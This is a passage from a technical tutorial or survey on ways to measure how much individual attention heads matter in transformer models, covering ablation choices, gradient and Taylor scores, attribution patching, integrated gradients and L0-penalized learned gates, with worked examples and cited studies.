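A trained constant might also activate a mechanism that the model does not normally use for the task. Li and Janson raise this concern about circuits, where they replace many components at once. They consider such activation unlikely for complex tasks, because dormant mechanisms would waste the model's capacity. The self-repair that McGrath and colleagues measured is a reason to be less confident that it is unlikely.

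### Results that depend on the replacement

A May 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, *Zero and mean ablation disagree about which head drives this*, describes a finding that disappeared when its author changed the replacement. The author was looking for the head behind one feature in layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, a model with about 2 billion parameters. The feature came from a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks the residual stream down into thousands of separate signals. This one became active at the second occurrence of a repeated word. The table shows how much its activity changed after the removal of each head:

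| Head | Zero ablation | Mean ablation |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | −57% | +7% |
| 6 | −12% | +1% |
| 0 | −19% | +4% |
| 2 | about 0% | +14% |

In the post, replacing head outputs with zeros makes head 3 look like the source of the feature, but replacing them with their means makes no head look like the source. The author had half drafted an explanation based on head 3 before trying means. The post attributes the disagreement to the use of zeros, which never occurred as head outputs in training. A large constant part in head 3's output would also produce this pattern.

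But the mean-ablation result has its own weakness. The average comes from the 2,000 test sequences, which all end with a repeated token. If head 3 responds the same way to any repetition, the average includes at least part of that response, so mean ablation leaves that part in place. Averaging over ordinary text would better test whether head 3 signals repetition.

*Successor Heads* examines a head in the 1.4-billion-parameter model Pythia that raises the probability of the next item in a sequence, such as "Tuesday" after "Monday". The researchers replaced the head's output with its mean over 128 random passages from a large and varied collection of text. Because the passages were so varied, they could see everything the head was useful for, including completing acronyms, copying earlier words, and favoring numbers greater than an earlier one. If the mean had come only from lists of weekdays,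 it would have included any general preference for weekday names, and the score would have measured only how well the head picks the right day.

In pruning, the replacement can determine how many heads seem necessary. García-Carrasco and colleagues pruned GPT-2 small for the task of predicting the last letter of a three-letter acronym. They went from the last layer to the first and permanently removed each component whose ablation changed the predictions by less than a threshold. At the same threshold, they generally had to keep more components with zero ablation than with mean ablation. With zero ablation, they could shrink the model by at most about 20% before accuracy collapsed. With mean ablation, they shrank it by 33%, keeping all the feed-forward blocks but only 2 of the 144 heads, and it still got every validation example right.

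Two heads survived, compared with the eight that an earlier study had identified by hand for this task. On the IOI task, the pruned models kept an average of 57% of the heads in the published circuit. García-Carrasco and colleagues suggest that the choice of ablation is one reason fewer heads remained. Earlier studies sometimes used resampling, which can make a head look important even if replacing its output with its average would work just as well.

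Miller and colleagues found an even sharper contrast in a Pythia 2.8B circuit that names the sport a famous athlete plays. The original researchers had tested the circuit by replacing everything outside it with averages. With resampled values instead, its score fell to zero. The averages may have supplied something the circuit needs on every prompt. Miller and colleagues note that the original researchers were not trying to find a complete circuit, so the result does not refute their main claim.

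### Results that do not

Sometimes it makes little difference whether a head's output is replaced with zeros or with a mean. In *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models*, replacing the outputs of the five most important heads with zeros caused the 40-point drop on GSM8K. Using means caused a drop of about 36 points, a difference smaller than the variation between samples of the data. The forum post also describes a second feature, which fell by about 30% under both methods when the author removed head 6.

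In the linear example, the zero score minus the mean score is μ², the square of the offset, so running both ablations is an easy way to check how much the offset matters. If the two scores are similar, the constant part of the head's output probably matters little on that data. If zero ablation does much more damage, the zero score may reflect the offset more than anything the head computes from the input.

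The best method may depend on the model and the setting. Pochinkov, Pasero and Shibayama (2024) found this for neurons in language and vision models when they tested zero, mean and resample ablation, along with a method of their own.

Park and colleagues defend zero ablation for finding which heads a model needs for mathematical reasoning after additional training on such problems. Their prompts varied in length, subject and stage of reasoning, so it was hard to choose an appropriate average for mean ablation. In a pilot test on a 1.5-billion-parameter model, they used mean ablation on two groups of five heads, one that had become active during the reasoning training and one from the original model. Removing either group lowered the score on a set of competition problems from about 60 to about 50.

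They therefore chose zeros, as a deliberately aggressive test of turning a group of heads completely off. In the main experiment on the same benchmark, the model scored 66.2 intact, 59.0 without the new reasoning heads and 53.0 without the original model's heads. They claim only that a large drop after complete removal shows that the model needs those heads, and they leave resample, counterfactual and optimal ablation to future work.

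That claim is modest enough to be fair, but the pilot is a weak reason to reject mean ablation. Two groups of heads may be equally important, and a method that separates them more clearly is not necessarily more accurate. The extra separation under zero ablation could come from the offsets. When they also zeroed a third group of heads, taken from the model's circuits for a general-knowledge quiz, the model's score fell to 0 on all four reasoning benchmarks. Those heads may be essential to reasoning, or removing them may have left the model unable to do anything, and zero ablation alone cannot distinguish between the two.

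## Gradient and Taylor estimates

Ablation takes a separate run for each head, but gradients estimate every head's effect at once. A gradient measures how the loss changes when the gate on a head's output closes very slightly, and the estimate assumes the loss keeps changing at that rate until the gate is fully closed.

### From the gate to the gradient

Let L(g) be the loss on one input when a head's gate is g and every other gate is 1. A first-order Taylor expansion replaces the curve L with its tangent at g = 1:

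L(g) ≈ L(1) + (g − 1) L′(1).

Setting g to 0 gives the estimated rise in loss when the head is removed:

L(0) − L(1) ≈ −L′(1).

The head adds g h_i to the residual stream at each position i, so by the chain rule

L′(1) = Σ_i h_i · ∂L/∂h_i.

Each term is the dot product of the head's output with the gradient of the loss at that output. For example, if a head acts at one position, with output (2, −1) and gradient (−0.3, 0.1), the dot product is −0.6 − 0.1 = −0.7, so removing the head should raise the loss by about 0.7.

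One forward pass computes the outputs of all the heads. Backpropagation, the algorithm that computes gradients during training, then works backward from the loss and computes ∂L/∂h for every head in one backward pass. A backward pass takes roughly twice as long as a forward pass, so scoring 144 heads this way takes about as long as three forward passes, while ablation requires 145.

The gradient includes the head's influence through later layers, so this first-order score approximates the total effect and not the direct effect.

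The metric need not be the loss, but some metrics do not work for first-order scores. The KL divergence that Li and Janson used is at its minimum when all gates are open, so its slope there is zero and every head would get a score of 0.

### The formula of Michel and colleagues

The best-known version of the score comes from Michel and colleagues, who average its absolute value over the data:

I_h = E_x |∂L(x)/∂g_h| = E_x |h(x) · ∂L(x)/∂h(x)|.

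Here E_x is the average over inputs x, and the dot product covers all token positions. They computed the score on all or part of the training data.

They point out that this is equivalent to a method for image networks that Molchanov, Tyree and colleagues (2016) derived in *Pruning Convolutional Neural Networks for Resource Efficient Inference*. That method scores feature maps, the grids of values that a network's filters produce from an image. It approximates the change in loss when a feature map becomes zero, using only the first-order term of the Taylor expansion. The formula also divides by the number of values in the map, but this number is the same throughout a layer, so it cancels out when Molchanov and colleagues rescale the scores within each layer.

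### Absolute values before or after averaging

Suppose that removing one head would raise the loss by 2 on one input and lower it by 2 on another, while removing a second head would raise it by 0.5 on both:

| Head | Input 1 | Input 2 | Average first, then absolute value | Absolute value first, then average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | +2 | −2 | 0 | 2 |
| Second | +0.5 | +0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Taking the absolute value before averaging over examples, rather than after, can change which head ranks highest. Michel and colleagues take it before averaging and call this crucial, because large positive and negative contributions would otherwise cancel.

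Multiplying a head's output by g has the same effect as multiplying its output matrix W_O by g. Training adjusts W_O until small changes no longer reduce the average loss, so in a well-trained model, positive and negative values of ∂L/∂g almost cancel when averaged over the training data, for every head. Molchanov and colleagues make the same observation about feature maps, but argue that the spread of the values is still informative. If the values follow a normal distribution around zero, their average absolute value is about 0.8 times their standard deviation.

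Michel and colleagues' formula therefore estimates how much removing the head would change the loss on a typical input, whether up or down, rather than the average ablation effect. A head that helps on half the inputs and does equal harm on the rest gets a high score, even though removing it would leave the average loss unchanged.

It is easy to compute the wrong version by accident. If all the examples in a batch share one gate, the backward pass returns the sum of their derivatives, so the +2 and −2 cancel before the program takes the absolute value. Giving each example its own gate avoids this.

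### Keeping or dropping the sign

For the four-head example, the derivatives of f = 4[1 − (1 − a)(1 − b)] + 3c − d are

∂f/∂a = 4(1 − b), ∂f/∂b = 4(1 − a), ∂f/∂c = 3, ∂f/∂d = −1.

With all gates open, the first two are zero. Because f measures performance and not loss, a positive derivative means that the head helps.

| Head | Ablation effect | Signed gradient | Absolute gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
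| A | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| C | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| D | −1 | −1 | 1 |

The signed gradients match the ablation effects exactly, because f is linear in each gate when the others are fixed. Taking absolute values moves the harmful head D above the duplicates A and B.

An engineer who prunes the two heads with the lowest absolute scores deletes A and B, and performance falls from 6 to 2. If the engineer uses signed scores instead, they delete D and one of the duplicates, and performance rises to 7.

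Molchanov and colleagues removed each of the 4,224 feature maps of an image classifier in turn and recorded the exact change in loss. They then pruned the network in the order of these changes, without retraining it or updating the order. Starting with the smallest absolute changes preserved more accuracy than starting with the maps whose removal lowered the loss. They suggest that removing a map with a large effect destabilizes the network even if the loss falls at first. This result comes from one network whose units were not attention heads, but it shows that a component is not necessarily safe to delete just because removing it lowers the loss.

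The sign of the derivative is more clearly useful for explaining a single prediction. In *Reallocating Attention Across Layers to Reduce Multimodal Hallucination*, Lu, Chu and colleagues (2025) compute the gate derivatives for one next token at a time, in models that reason about images and text. They call a head supportive if increasing its output would lower the loss, and potentially harmful if doing so would raise the loss.

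However, they describe placing the gates on head-sized slices of the attention output after the output projection, the same error Huang found in an ablation program. If their program follows this description, their maps do not show the influence of single heads. Their main method does not depend on these maps, because it selects heads by their attention to the image and rescales them before the projection.

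### Normalizing within layers

Gradients can be systematically larger in some layers than in others, which makes raw scores hard to compare across a model. A common remedy is to divide each score by the norm of the scores in its layer, using either the l2 norm (the square root of the sum of squares) or the l1 norm (the sum of absolute values).

Molchanov and colleagues tested how well their scores matched the absolute ablation effects in the 4,224-map network. The rank correlation averaged 0.73 within single layers but was only 0.14 across the whole network, because the raw scores ranked the early layers too high. Dividing the scores by the l2 norm raised the network-wide correlation to 0.73. In another test, the same step raised the correlation from 0.02 to 0.70.

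Michel and colleagues adopted the l2 norm for attention heads because of these results. In *Why Can You Lay Off Heads?*, Chiang and Chen (2021) later compared the l1 norm, the l2 norm and no normalization by pruning a 384-head version of RoBERTa, a language model related to BERT. They pruned it for four tasks, with five training runs for each. When they removed the same share of heads, the l1 norm preserved performance best.

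The two norms can produce different rankings. Suppose one layer has four heads with scores of 6, 3, 0.5 and 0.5, and another has four heads that all score 1:

| Head | Raw score | l1 norm | l2 norm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uneven layer, strongest | 6 | 0.60 | 0.89 |
| Uneven layer, second | 3 | 0.30 | 0.44 |
| Uneven layer, other two | 0.5 | 0.05 | 0.07 |
| Even layer, each head | 1 | 0.25 | 0.50 |

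The second head of the uneven layer ranks above the heads of the even layer under the l1 norm but below them under the l2 norm.

Normalization also removes real differences between layers. If a layer contributes almost nothing, its best head can still get a score close to 1. Lu and colleagues offer a second option, which is to divide every score by the total for the whole model. The scores then add up to 1, but their order doesn't change, so this does not correct for differences in scale between layers.

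### When the slope is misleading

A gradient describes the loss close to the intact model, but removing a head is a large change. If the loss is nearly flat around g = 1 and steep further away, the first-order score is far too low, a problem called saturation.

Suppose a model has to choose between two names, and a single head gives the right name a lead of 6 logits. With the gate at g, the lead is 6g and the loss is log(1 + e^(−6g)). The model is almost certain of its answer, so closing the gate slightly makes little difference. Now take another head that gives the right answer a lead of 1 logit on a different set of inputs:

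| Lead from the head | First-order score | Actual rise in loss |
|---|---|---|
| 6 logits | 0.015 | 0.691 |
| 1 logit | 0.269 | 0.380 |

The first head has the larger ablation effect, but its first-order score is about 18 times lower than the second head's.

If the metric is instead the logit difference, the estimates for these two heads are 6 and 1, which are exactly right because this metric is linear in the logits. Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) note the same advantage in *AtP*, but they warn that the logit difference depends on which wrong answer the researcher picks, which they consider a problem when several answers are plausible.

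Heads A and B also have flat slopes, but their single-head ablation effects are 0, so this is not saturation. The gradient estimates those effects correctly and, like single-head ablation, misses the pair's joint contribution.

For pruning, a simple remedy is to recompute the gradients after each removal. Once A is gone, the derivative for B is 4(1 − 0) = 4, and B becomes the most important head. *Greedy-Gnorm* (2026) recommends this for all gradient-based scores, because removing any head changes the gradients of the others. Each pruning step then requires one more forward and backward pass over the data.

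### Second-order scores

Another way to correct for curvature is to keep the next term of the Taylor expansion:

L(0) − L(1) ≈ −L′(1) + ½ L″(1).

For the head with the 6-logit lead, adding the second-order term raises the estimate from 0.015 to 0.059. This is still less than a tenth of the true value, 0.691, because the second derivative, like the first, describes only the region around g = 1.

The second derivatives for several heads form a matrix called the Hessian. Its diagonal contains one entry per head, and the other entries correspond to pairs of heads. In the four-head example, the diagonal entries for A and B are both zero, so a score that uses only the diagonal is still 0 for each of them. The entry for the pair is −4, which correctly gives the 4-point loss from removing both, but a model with 144 heads has 10,296 pairs to account for.

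Optimal Brain Damage, a pruning method from 1990, uses the diagonal of the Hessian and ignores the first-order term because the average gradient is close to zero after training. Fisher scores approximate the second derivative with the average squared gradient. This avoids computing second derivatives, but the scores are never negative, so they cannot identify harmful heads.

Molchanov and colleagues found that neither their first-order method nor Optimal Brain Damage, a second-order method, was always better. In the network with 4,224 feature maps, the first-order method matched the ablation ranking more closely, at 0.73 against 0.65 for the best version of the second-order method. In a network trained on ImageNet, a much larger image collection, the second-order method was closer, at 0.72 against 0.55. It was also 30 times slower to compute in their implementation, although they say that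 a better one could reduce the extra time to 50%. *T3-Vis* (Li, Xiao and colleagues, 2021), a tool for visualizing transformers, uses a first-order head score to avoid the computation that the Hessian requires.

### Attribution patching

The scores so far estimate the effect of zero ablation. The same idea works for any replacement. If a head's output changes from h(x) to some other value h′, the tangent gives

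change in L ≈ (h′ − h(x)) · ∂L/∂h.

Setting h′ to zero gives the earlier score. Setting it to the head's average output estimates mean ablation, and setting it to the head's output on a matched prompt estimates counterfactual ablation. The error of a linear approximation usually grows with the size of the step, so estimates tend to be better when h′ is close to the original output. For a head with a large constant offset, a matched prompt may therefore be much safer than zeros.

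When h′ comes from another prompt, the method is called attribution patching. Nanda presented it in *Attribution Patching* as a fast approximation to activation patching, which inserts the actual value from the other prompt and needs a separate forward pass for each component. Attribution patching scores every component with two forward passes, one for each prompt, and one backward pass.

Kramár and colleagues at Google DeepMind recommend using the gradient estimate as a filter. A researcher first ranks all components by the estimate, then measures the true effects of those near the top. This exposes inflated scores. Estimates that are far too low are a more serious problem, because the researcher may never test those components. Most of their paper is about these false negatives.

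The researchers tested attribution patching on Pythia language models with 410 million to 12 billion parameters. They treated each head's query, key, value and output at each token position as separate components, and compared the estimated ranking with the one from activation patching. Attribution patching found the most important components with less computation than the alternatives they tried, which patched components in random order, in fixed blocks or in random subsets. It was only somewhat less effective when the two prompts were unrelated passages of text.

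### False negatives and AtP\*

Many of the false negatives were queries and keys, and Kramár and colleagues trace them to saturated attention. Suppose a head attends to only two tokens, and the scaled dot product for the first is higher by 8, which gives it a softmax weight of 0.9997. A query from the other prompt changes the difference from +8 to −2 and reduces the weight to 0.12. The true change is −0.88, but the softmax is so flat at +8 that the tangent predicts a change of only −0.003.

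Their correction, the QK fix, computes the new attention weights exactly and uses the gradient only for the rest of the model:

change in L ≈ (new weights − old weights) · ∂L/∂(weights).

For all queries and keys together, this takes less computation than two forward passes.

The QK fix does not change the estimate for a head's output, which comes after that head's own softmax. If changing the output would shift a saturated attention pattern in a later head, the estimate can still be far too low. The fix therefore helps less when a researcher scores only whole heads than when they score queries and keys.

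The other source of false negatives is cancellation. Suppose a head's direct effect is +5 and its indirect effect through later layers is −4.8, perhaps because of self-repair. The total effect is 0.2. If the tangent overestimates the size of the indirect effect by 4%, the estimated total is 5 − 4.992 = 0.008, or 1/25 of the true value.

GradDrop addresses this by running the backward pass once per layer, each time blocking the gradient through that layer. When it blocks the layer responsible for the −4.8, the estimate becomes 5, and the head stands out. The final score is the average of the absolute values of these estimates, after a small adjustment for the runs that block the head's own layer. Attribution patching with both corrections is called AtP\*.

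The evidence for cancellation is incomplete. GradDrop recovered three neurons in particular in the 12-billion-parameter model. Two had direct effects 5 and 12 times as large as their total effects, as expected if direct and indirect effects partly cancel. The third had no direct effect, so any cancellation must have been between different indirect paths.

Kramár and colleagues recommend the full AtP\* for a single pair of prompts. For attention components over many prompts, they recommend only the QK fix, because cancellation varies from prompt to prompt and matters less on average. To check for important components that the method may have missed, they patch random subsets of the components outside the top group and use the results to calculate an upper limit on the largest effect among those components.

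They tested how well the estimates rank components, not whether the estimated sizes were accurate, and they used few prompt pairs and one family of models. The ranking they treat as correct averages signed effects over prompts before taking the absolute value, while their estimates take the absolute value first. A component that matters for only one name can therefore score low in that ranking, even though its effect on that name is real.

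### Integrated gradients

Since the slope at one point can mislead, another remedy averages the slopes at many points. Integrated gradients opens all the gates together, from 0 to 1, and averages each head's derivative along the way:

score of head h = ∫₀¹ ∂f/∂g_h (t, t, …, t) dt.

In the four-head example, the derivative for A is 4(1 − b). On this path b = t, so the score is the average of 4(1 − t) from 0 to 1, which is 2. Head B also gets 2. The derivatives for C and D are constant, so their scores are 3 and −1.

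The scores add up to 2 + 2 + 3 − 1 = 6, the difference between the performance with all gates open and with all gates closed. The scores always add up to this difference, because the rate at which f changes along the path is the sum of the heads' derivatives. In this example, the scores also equal the heads' Shapley values.

The average slope depends on the path. If only A's gate moves and all the others stay open, it is exactly A's single-head ablation effect, which is 0. Moving one gate at a time corrects for curvature and would give the correct 0.691 for the head with the 6-logit lead, but it does not help with duplicates and takes more compute than ablating the head. Opening all the gates together handles both curvature and duplicates, and it scores every head at once.

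However, the scores now depend on how the model behaves with all its heads at, say, 30% strength. The model never operated in this state during training, so the objection to zero ablation applies here too. The method also needs a forward and a backward pass for each point on the path.

### An early study of attention attribution

In *Self-Attention Attribution*, Hao, Dong and colleagues (2020) applied integrated gradients to BERT, scaling the attention weights rather than gates. For one layer at a time, they increased all the weights from zero to their normal values in 20 steps and averaged the gradient of the model's output across the steps. Multiplying this average by the weight gives a score for each pair of tokens in each head. A head's importance is its highest score for any pair, averaged over inputs.

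The scores often differed from the attention weights. In one example, a token that only marks the end of a sentence had large weights but small scores. The highest scores connected "don't" in one sentence with "I know" in another, which makes sense because the model had to detect a contradiction.

Hao and colleagues compared this method with a first-order score by pruning BERT on MNLI, the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. They computed both scores on 200 examples and removed the lowest-ranked heads first. With 10% of the heads left, accuracy was about 60% with their method and about 40% with the first-order score, compared with about a third for random guessing. Hao and colleagues describe the two methods as competitive overall, so this gap was not typical.

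Their first-order score multiplies the gradient by the attention weights, whereas Michel and colleagues multiply it by the head's output. Summed over all token pairs, the result is the same, because doubling all of a head's weights doubles its output. In the comparison, however, one method averaged gradients along a path, took the highest score for any token pair and used the probability of the right answer, while the other used a single gradient and the loss. The experiment therefore does not show how much of the gap came from integration.

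The method handles duplicate heads only when they are in the same layer. If heads A and B were in different layers, B would stay fully active while the weights in A's layer increased, and A would again get a score of 0.

### Recent uses

In *Importance Scoring of Transformer Attention Heads in Learning Tabular Data*, JadAllah, Akhter and colleagues (2026) applied the 2019 formula to transformers that classify rows of a table. They trained a model with 48 heads on each of 40 datasets and then removed 10, 20, 30 or 40 heads, starting with the lowest scores, starting with the highest scores, or at random. They tried each order on a normally trained model and on one whose gates they had set during training according to the scores.

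Of these six strategies, the two that removed low-scoring heads first gave the best result in 116 of 160 comparisons, or 72.5%. If all six were equally good, these two would win about 53 times. Random removal won 33 times, so the score was useful but far from reliable on any given dataset. The paper defines the score for a batch as the absolute value of a product summed over examples, positions and dimensions. This wording is unclear about whether examples with opposite signs cancel before the program takes the absolute value.

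Gradients also make it practical to study many behaviors in large models. In *Scaling Attention Head Analysis via Gradient-Based Attribution in Context-Aware Machine Translation*, Maka, Semerci and colleagues (2026) examined how four models use context to translate ambiguous text, covering 50 phenomena and four language directions. They computed the gradient of a max-margin loss with respect to the attention weights. This loss is low when the right token leads the alternatives by a clear margin. Some heads improved the translation when they attended to any of several relations between words. How strongly a head normally attended to a relation did not necessarily match the effect on performance.

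On three of the models and two language directions, the gradient scores agreed with the measured effects of increasing the heads' attention to particular tokens. This is a fair test of a gradient, which describes how the model responds to a change in attention. It does not show that the scores would predict the damage from removing a head.

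## Learned gates with a penalty on the number of heads

Most of the scores so far close one gate at a time, or estimate the effect of doing so. Another approach trains all the gates together and charges a fixed cost for every head that stays open, so that training looks for a small set of heads that still performs well. The quantity to minimize is

loss of the gated model + λ × (number of gates that are not zero),

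where λ is the cost per head. Researchers call the second term an L0 penalty.

### Why gradient descent cannot train a count

Gradient descent moves each gate in the direction that lowers the total, but a count of open gates gives it no direction because the count's slope is zero except where a gate is at exactly 0. A gate at 0.8, 0.3 or 0.001 counts as one open gate, and the count drops by 1 only when the gate reaches 0.

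An L1 penalty, which is proportional to the sum of the gates' values, does have a slope, but it also shrinks the gates of heads the model needs. Suppose the loss is (1 − g)² for a head with gate g, and the penalty's weight λ is 0.5. With an L1 penalty, the best gate value is 0.75, so the head stays but loses a quarter of its strength. With an L0 penalty, the best value is 1, because the penalty is the same for a partly closed gate as for an open one.

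Louizos, Welling and Kingma (2017), in *Learning Sparse Neural Networks through L0 Regularization*, solved the problem by making the gates random. If each gate is open with some probability, the expected number of open gates is the sum of these probabilities, which changes smoothly. The gated model's loss is harder to handle because a gate that is always either 0 or 1 still jumps between the two, and general-purpose methods for estimating gradients through such jumps are very noisy. Louizos and colleagues therefore designed a gate that can be exactly 0, exactly 1, or any value in between.

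### Building the hard concrete gate

Each head has one trainable number, log α, and a higher value makes its gate more likely to be open. For every training batch, the program draws a value for the gate in four steps:

1. Draw a random number u, with every value between 0 and 1 equally likely.
2. Compute s = sigmoid((log u − log(1 − u) + log α) / β). The sigmoid function, 1/(1 + e^(−x)), turns any number into one between 0 and 1. The temperature β controls how close s tends to be to either end.
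3. Stretch the range with s̄ = s(ζ − γ) + γ, where γ is slightly below 0 and ζ slightly above 1.
4. Clip the result with z = min(1, max(0, s̄)).

The usual constants are β = 2/3, γ = −0.1 and ζ = 1.1. With log α at 0, four draws of u give:

| u | s | After stretching | Gate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.036 | −0.057 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| 0.7 | 0.781 | 0.837 | 0.837 |
| 0.9 | 0.964 | 1.057 | 1 |

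Without the stretching, s would get close to 0 or 1 but never reach either, so no head would be completely off during training.

Because the distribution of u does not depend on log α, backpropagation can treat each draw of u as a constant and compute how the gate, and through it the loss, changes with log α. If the gate is clipped, the gradient is zero and the draw provides no information about the loss. The noise is necessary because it makes some draws produce gates between 0 and 1, which do provide information.

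### The probability that a gate is open

The gate is closed when s̄ is 0 or less. With the usual constants, this happens when s is at most 1/12. Solving for u gives a closed formula:

P(gate is not 0) = sigmoid(log α − β log(−γ/ζ)).

Here β log(−γ/ζ) is (2/3) × log(1/11), or about −1.6, so the probability is sigmoid(log α + 1.6). It is about 0.83 when log α is 0 and about 0.20 when log α is −3. The penalty is λ times the sum of these probabilities over all heads, and gradient descent can minimize it without random draws.

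"Open" in this formula only means "not zero":

| log α | Exactly 0 | In between | Exactly 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| −3 | 0.80 | 0.19 | 0.01 |
| 0 | 0.17 | 0.66 | 0.17 |
| 3 | 0.01 | 0.19 | 0.80 |

After training, researchers use different rules to fix each gate's value. Three of these rules give different values for a gate with log α = −1. Louizos and colleagues put sigmoid(log α) through the same stretching and clipping, which gives 0.22. Voita and colleagues choose whichever of 0 and 1 is more probable, which gives 0. *Multi-Granular Node Pruning for Causal Circuit Discovery* (Haider, Rizwan and colleagues, 2025) keeps every component whose gate is more likely to be open than closed, which gives 1. The rules agree when log α is far from 0. Voita and colleagues found that their gates ended up almost certainly open or almost certainly closed, although the penalty does not encourage gates to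 be fully open.

### Pruning a translation model

Louizos and colleagues had used their gates to prune individual neurons and filters. In 2019, Voita and colleagues applied them to whole attention heads. They started from a fully trained English-to-Russian translation model, added a gate to each of the 48 heads in its encoder, and continued training with the penalty. They trained the encoder's weights along with the gates but froze the decoder, which writes the translation, because it might otherwise have taken over the work of the pruned heads.

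Pruning 38 of the 48 heads lowered the model's score by only 0.15 BLEU. On film subtitles, which are shorter and simpler, the loss was 0.25 BLEU with just 4 heads left. The heads that were pruned last mostly had a recognizable function, such as attending to the next word or linking a verb to its object. Voita and colleagues had also rated the heads by relevance and by the sharpness of their attention, and the pruning results broadly supported those ratings.

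A further experiment added gates to the decoder as well, for a total of 144 gated heads. Pruned to 75 heads, the model scored 29.62 BLEU, against 29.6 for the full model. A model trained from scratch with the same 75 heads scored 29.47. The gap was wider with 26 heads, where the pruned model scored 28.90 and the model trained from scratch scored 28.41. A head may therefore be useful during training even if the finished model can do without it.

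*Understanding Multi-Head Attention in Abstractive Summarization* (Baan, ter Hoeve and colleagues, 2019) applied the same method to a model that summarizes news articles. With 34 of its 64 heads pruned, the model's ROUGE-1 score, which measures overlap with human summaries, fell from 38.76 to 38.67. One pruned head attended to place names and had looked important for summarizing news. All the heads that attend to a fixed relative position survived.

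### Surviving heads and original heads

When the weights can change, a surviving head may not do what it did before. Voita and colleagues saw functions "drift" as they pruned more heads. Some heads that had attended to neighboring words began to track grammatical relations too, presumably because the heads that had tracked those relations had been pruned.

The summarization model changed in a similar way. When Baan and colleagues removed its heads one at a time before pruning, only one head, which had been trained to copy words from the article, had a significant effect on ROUGE-1. After pruning, six heads did. Pruning had removed some of the duplication among heads, and the remaining heads may also have gained new functions.

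Freezing the weights and training only the gates avoids this drift. *Differentiable Subset Pruning of Transformer Heads* (Li, Cotterell and Sachan, 2021) found that training gates and weights together gave better pruned models than training gates alone at almost every size. Joint training is therefore better for producing a small model, but freezing the weights is better for studying the original model.

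Even with frozen weights, the gates may not reveal how the model normally works. Haider and colleagues warn that if closed gates insert zeros or averages, training may build a new solution from the available components. They compare this to the finding that a large network with random weights can contain a smaller network that performs a task well. To prevent this, their closed gates insert a component's output from a matched prompt with a different answer, as in counterfactual ablation. The other components then have to overcome false information, and the gates keep those that distinguish the right answer from the wrong one.

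They trained hard concrete gates on the blocks, heads and neurons of GPT-2 small at the same time. On the IOI task, 34 of the 144 heads remained and accuracy was 95.8%. On the greater-than task, 9 heads remained and the model scored 99.2%. As with any counterfactual ablation, the remaining heads are only those needed to distinguish between the two answers.

### The four-head example with a cost per open gate

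For the four-head example, training should maximize f minus the cost of the open gates:

| Open heads | f | Cost 1 per head | Cost 3.5 per head |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A | 4 | 3 | 0.5 |
| C | 3 | 2 | −0.5 |
| A and C | 7 | 5 | 0 |
| A, B and C | 7 | 4 | −3.5 |
| All four | 6 | 2 | −8 |

With a penalty of 1 per head, the best choice is to keep C and either A or B, which are duplicates. With a penalty between 3 and 4, the best choice is to keep just A or just B, because C adds only 3 points, less than the penalty for keeping it. Above 4, all the gates close.

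The choice between A and B is arbitrary. Suppose the penalty is 1 per open gate, and the gates for A and B are open with probabilities a and b. Raising a improves the total at a rate of 4(1 − b) − 1, and raising b improves it at a rate of 4(1 − a) − 1. Both rates are zero when a and b are 0.75, but this balance is unstable. If noise pushes a up to 0.80, the rate for b becomes −0.2, so b falls. The rate for a then becomes positive, so a rises further. One gate ends up open and the other closed, and different random draws could have reversed the result.

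A single run therefore selects a set of heads without ranking them. To rank them, a researcher can retrain the gates at many penalties and record the penalty at which each head closes. If A is the duplicate that survives, it closes at 4, C closes at 3, and B closes at any penalty above 0. D would open only if the penalty were below −1, which would reward open gates. The scores for A, B, C and D are 4, 0, 3 and −1. Single-head ablation gave both duplicates 0, but here one of them gets the full 4 points.

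A sweep over penalties does not always rank heads consistently. For example, two specialist heads might each add 4 points, while a generalist that does the same job adds 5 points alone, 2 alongside one specialist, and none alongside both. With a penalty of 1 per head, the best set is the two specialists, which score 6 after the penalty. With a penalty of 3.5, they score only 1, while the generalist alone scores 1.5. The generalist's gate is closed at the lower penalty and open at the higher one, so no single cutoff describes it.

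### Getting the number of heads one wants

The penalty controls the number of heads only indirectly. When Li and colleagues used the method of Voita and colleagues to prune the 144 heads of BERT, the number of surviving heads often fluctuated as λ rose, rather than falling steadily. Raising λ from 0.0009 to 0.0014 cut the number from 30 to 11, and no λ they tried kept more than 117 heads. These irregularities also make it hard to rank the heads by sweeping λ.

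Their own method lets the user choose the number of heads, K, in advance. Each head has a trainable score, and the program adds random noise to the scores before selecting the K highest. Softening this selection makes it trainable, and gradually lowering the temperature makes it strict. In a BERT run with K = 12, the selected set stopped changing after 14,000 steps, but without the falling temperature it never settled.

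The result can also depend on when the gates stop training. In *Layer-wise Pruning of Transformer Attention Heads for Efficient Language Modeling*, Shim, Choi and colleagues (2021) trained a language model's gates and weights together and found that heads kept disappearing. They had to fix the gates after 16,000 of 80,000 steps so that the remaining heads could adapt. They also raised the penalty gradually from zero, started each gate with an 88% chance of being open, and scaled up the remaining heads' outputs to make up for the missing ones. Without these three measures, the pruned model's perplexity, which measures how poorly a model predicts text, was 1.48 higher. The unpruned model's perplexity was 23.24.

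A statement such as "the model needs only a fifth of its heads" is thus incomplete unless it specifies the penalty and the training procedure. Sia, Mueller and Duh (2024) trained L0-penalized gates on GPT-Neo and BLOOM, two general language models that can translate when prompted. Only about 10% of the gates closed, which they contrast with the dedicated translation models, where most heads were dispensable. They suggest that the training data, the architecture or the training objective could explain the difference. But their maps of the gates come from a single penalty, λ = 0.01, and a higher penalty might have closed many more gates.

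### Causal Head Gating

An open gate can mean that the model needs the head, or that the head makes no difference and nothing pushed its gate closed. *Causal Head Gating* (Nam, Conklin and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes these cases by fitting the gates twice, once with pressure toward open and once with pressure toward closed. The model's weights stay frozen, and each head gets one gate between 0 and 1.

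They first fit the gates to predict the right text with no penalty. Starting from those gates, they fit once with a slight pressure toward 1, giving each gate a value G⁺, and once with a slight pressure toward 0, giving G⁻. The pressure acts on the inverse sigmoid of each gate, unlike an L0 penalty, and they keep it weak enough that the prediction loss dominates. A gate should move with the pressure only if its head has little effect on the task.

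| Type of head | G⁺ | G⁻ | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facilitating | High | High | G⁻ |
| Interfering | Low | Low | 1 − G⁺ |
| Irrelevant | High | Low | G⁺ × (1 − G⁻) |

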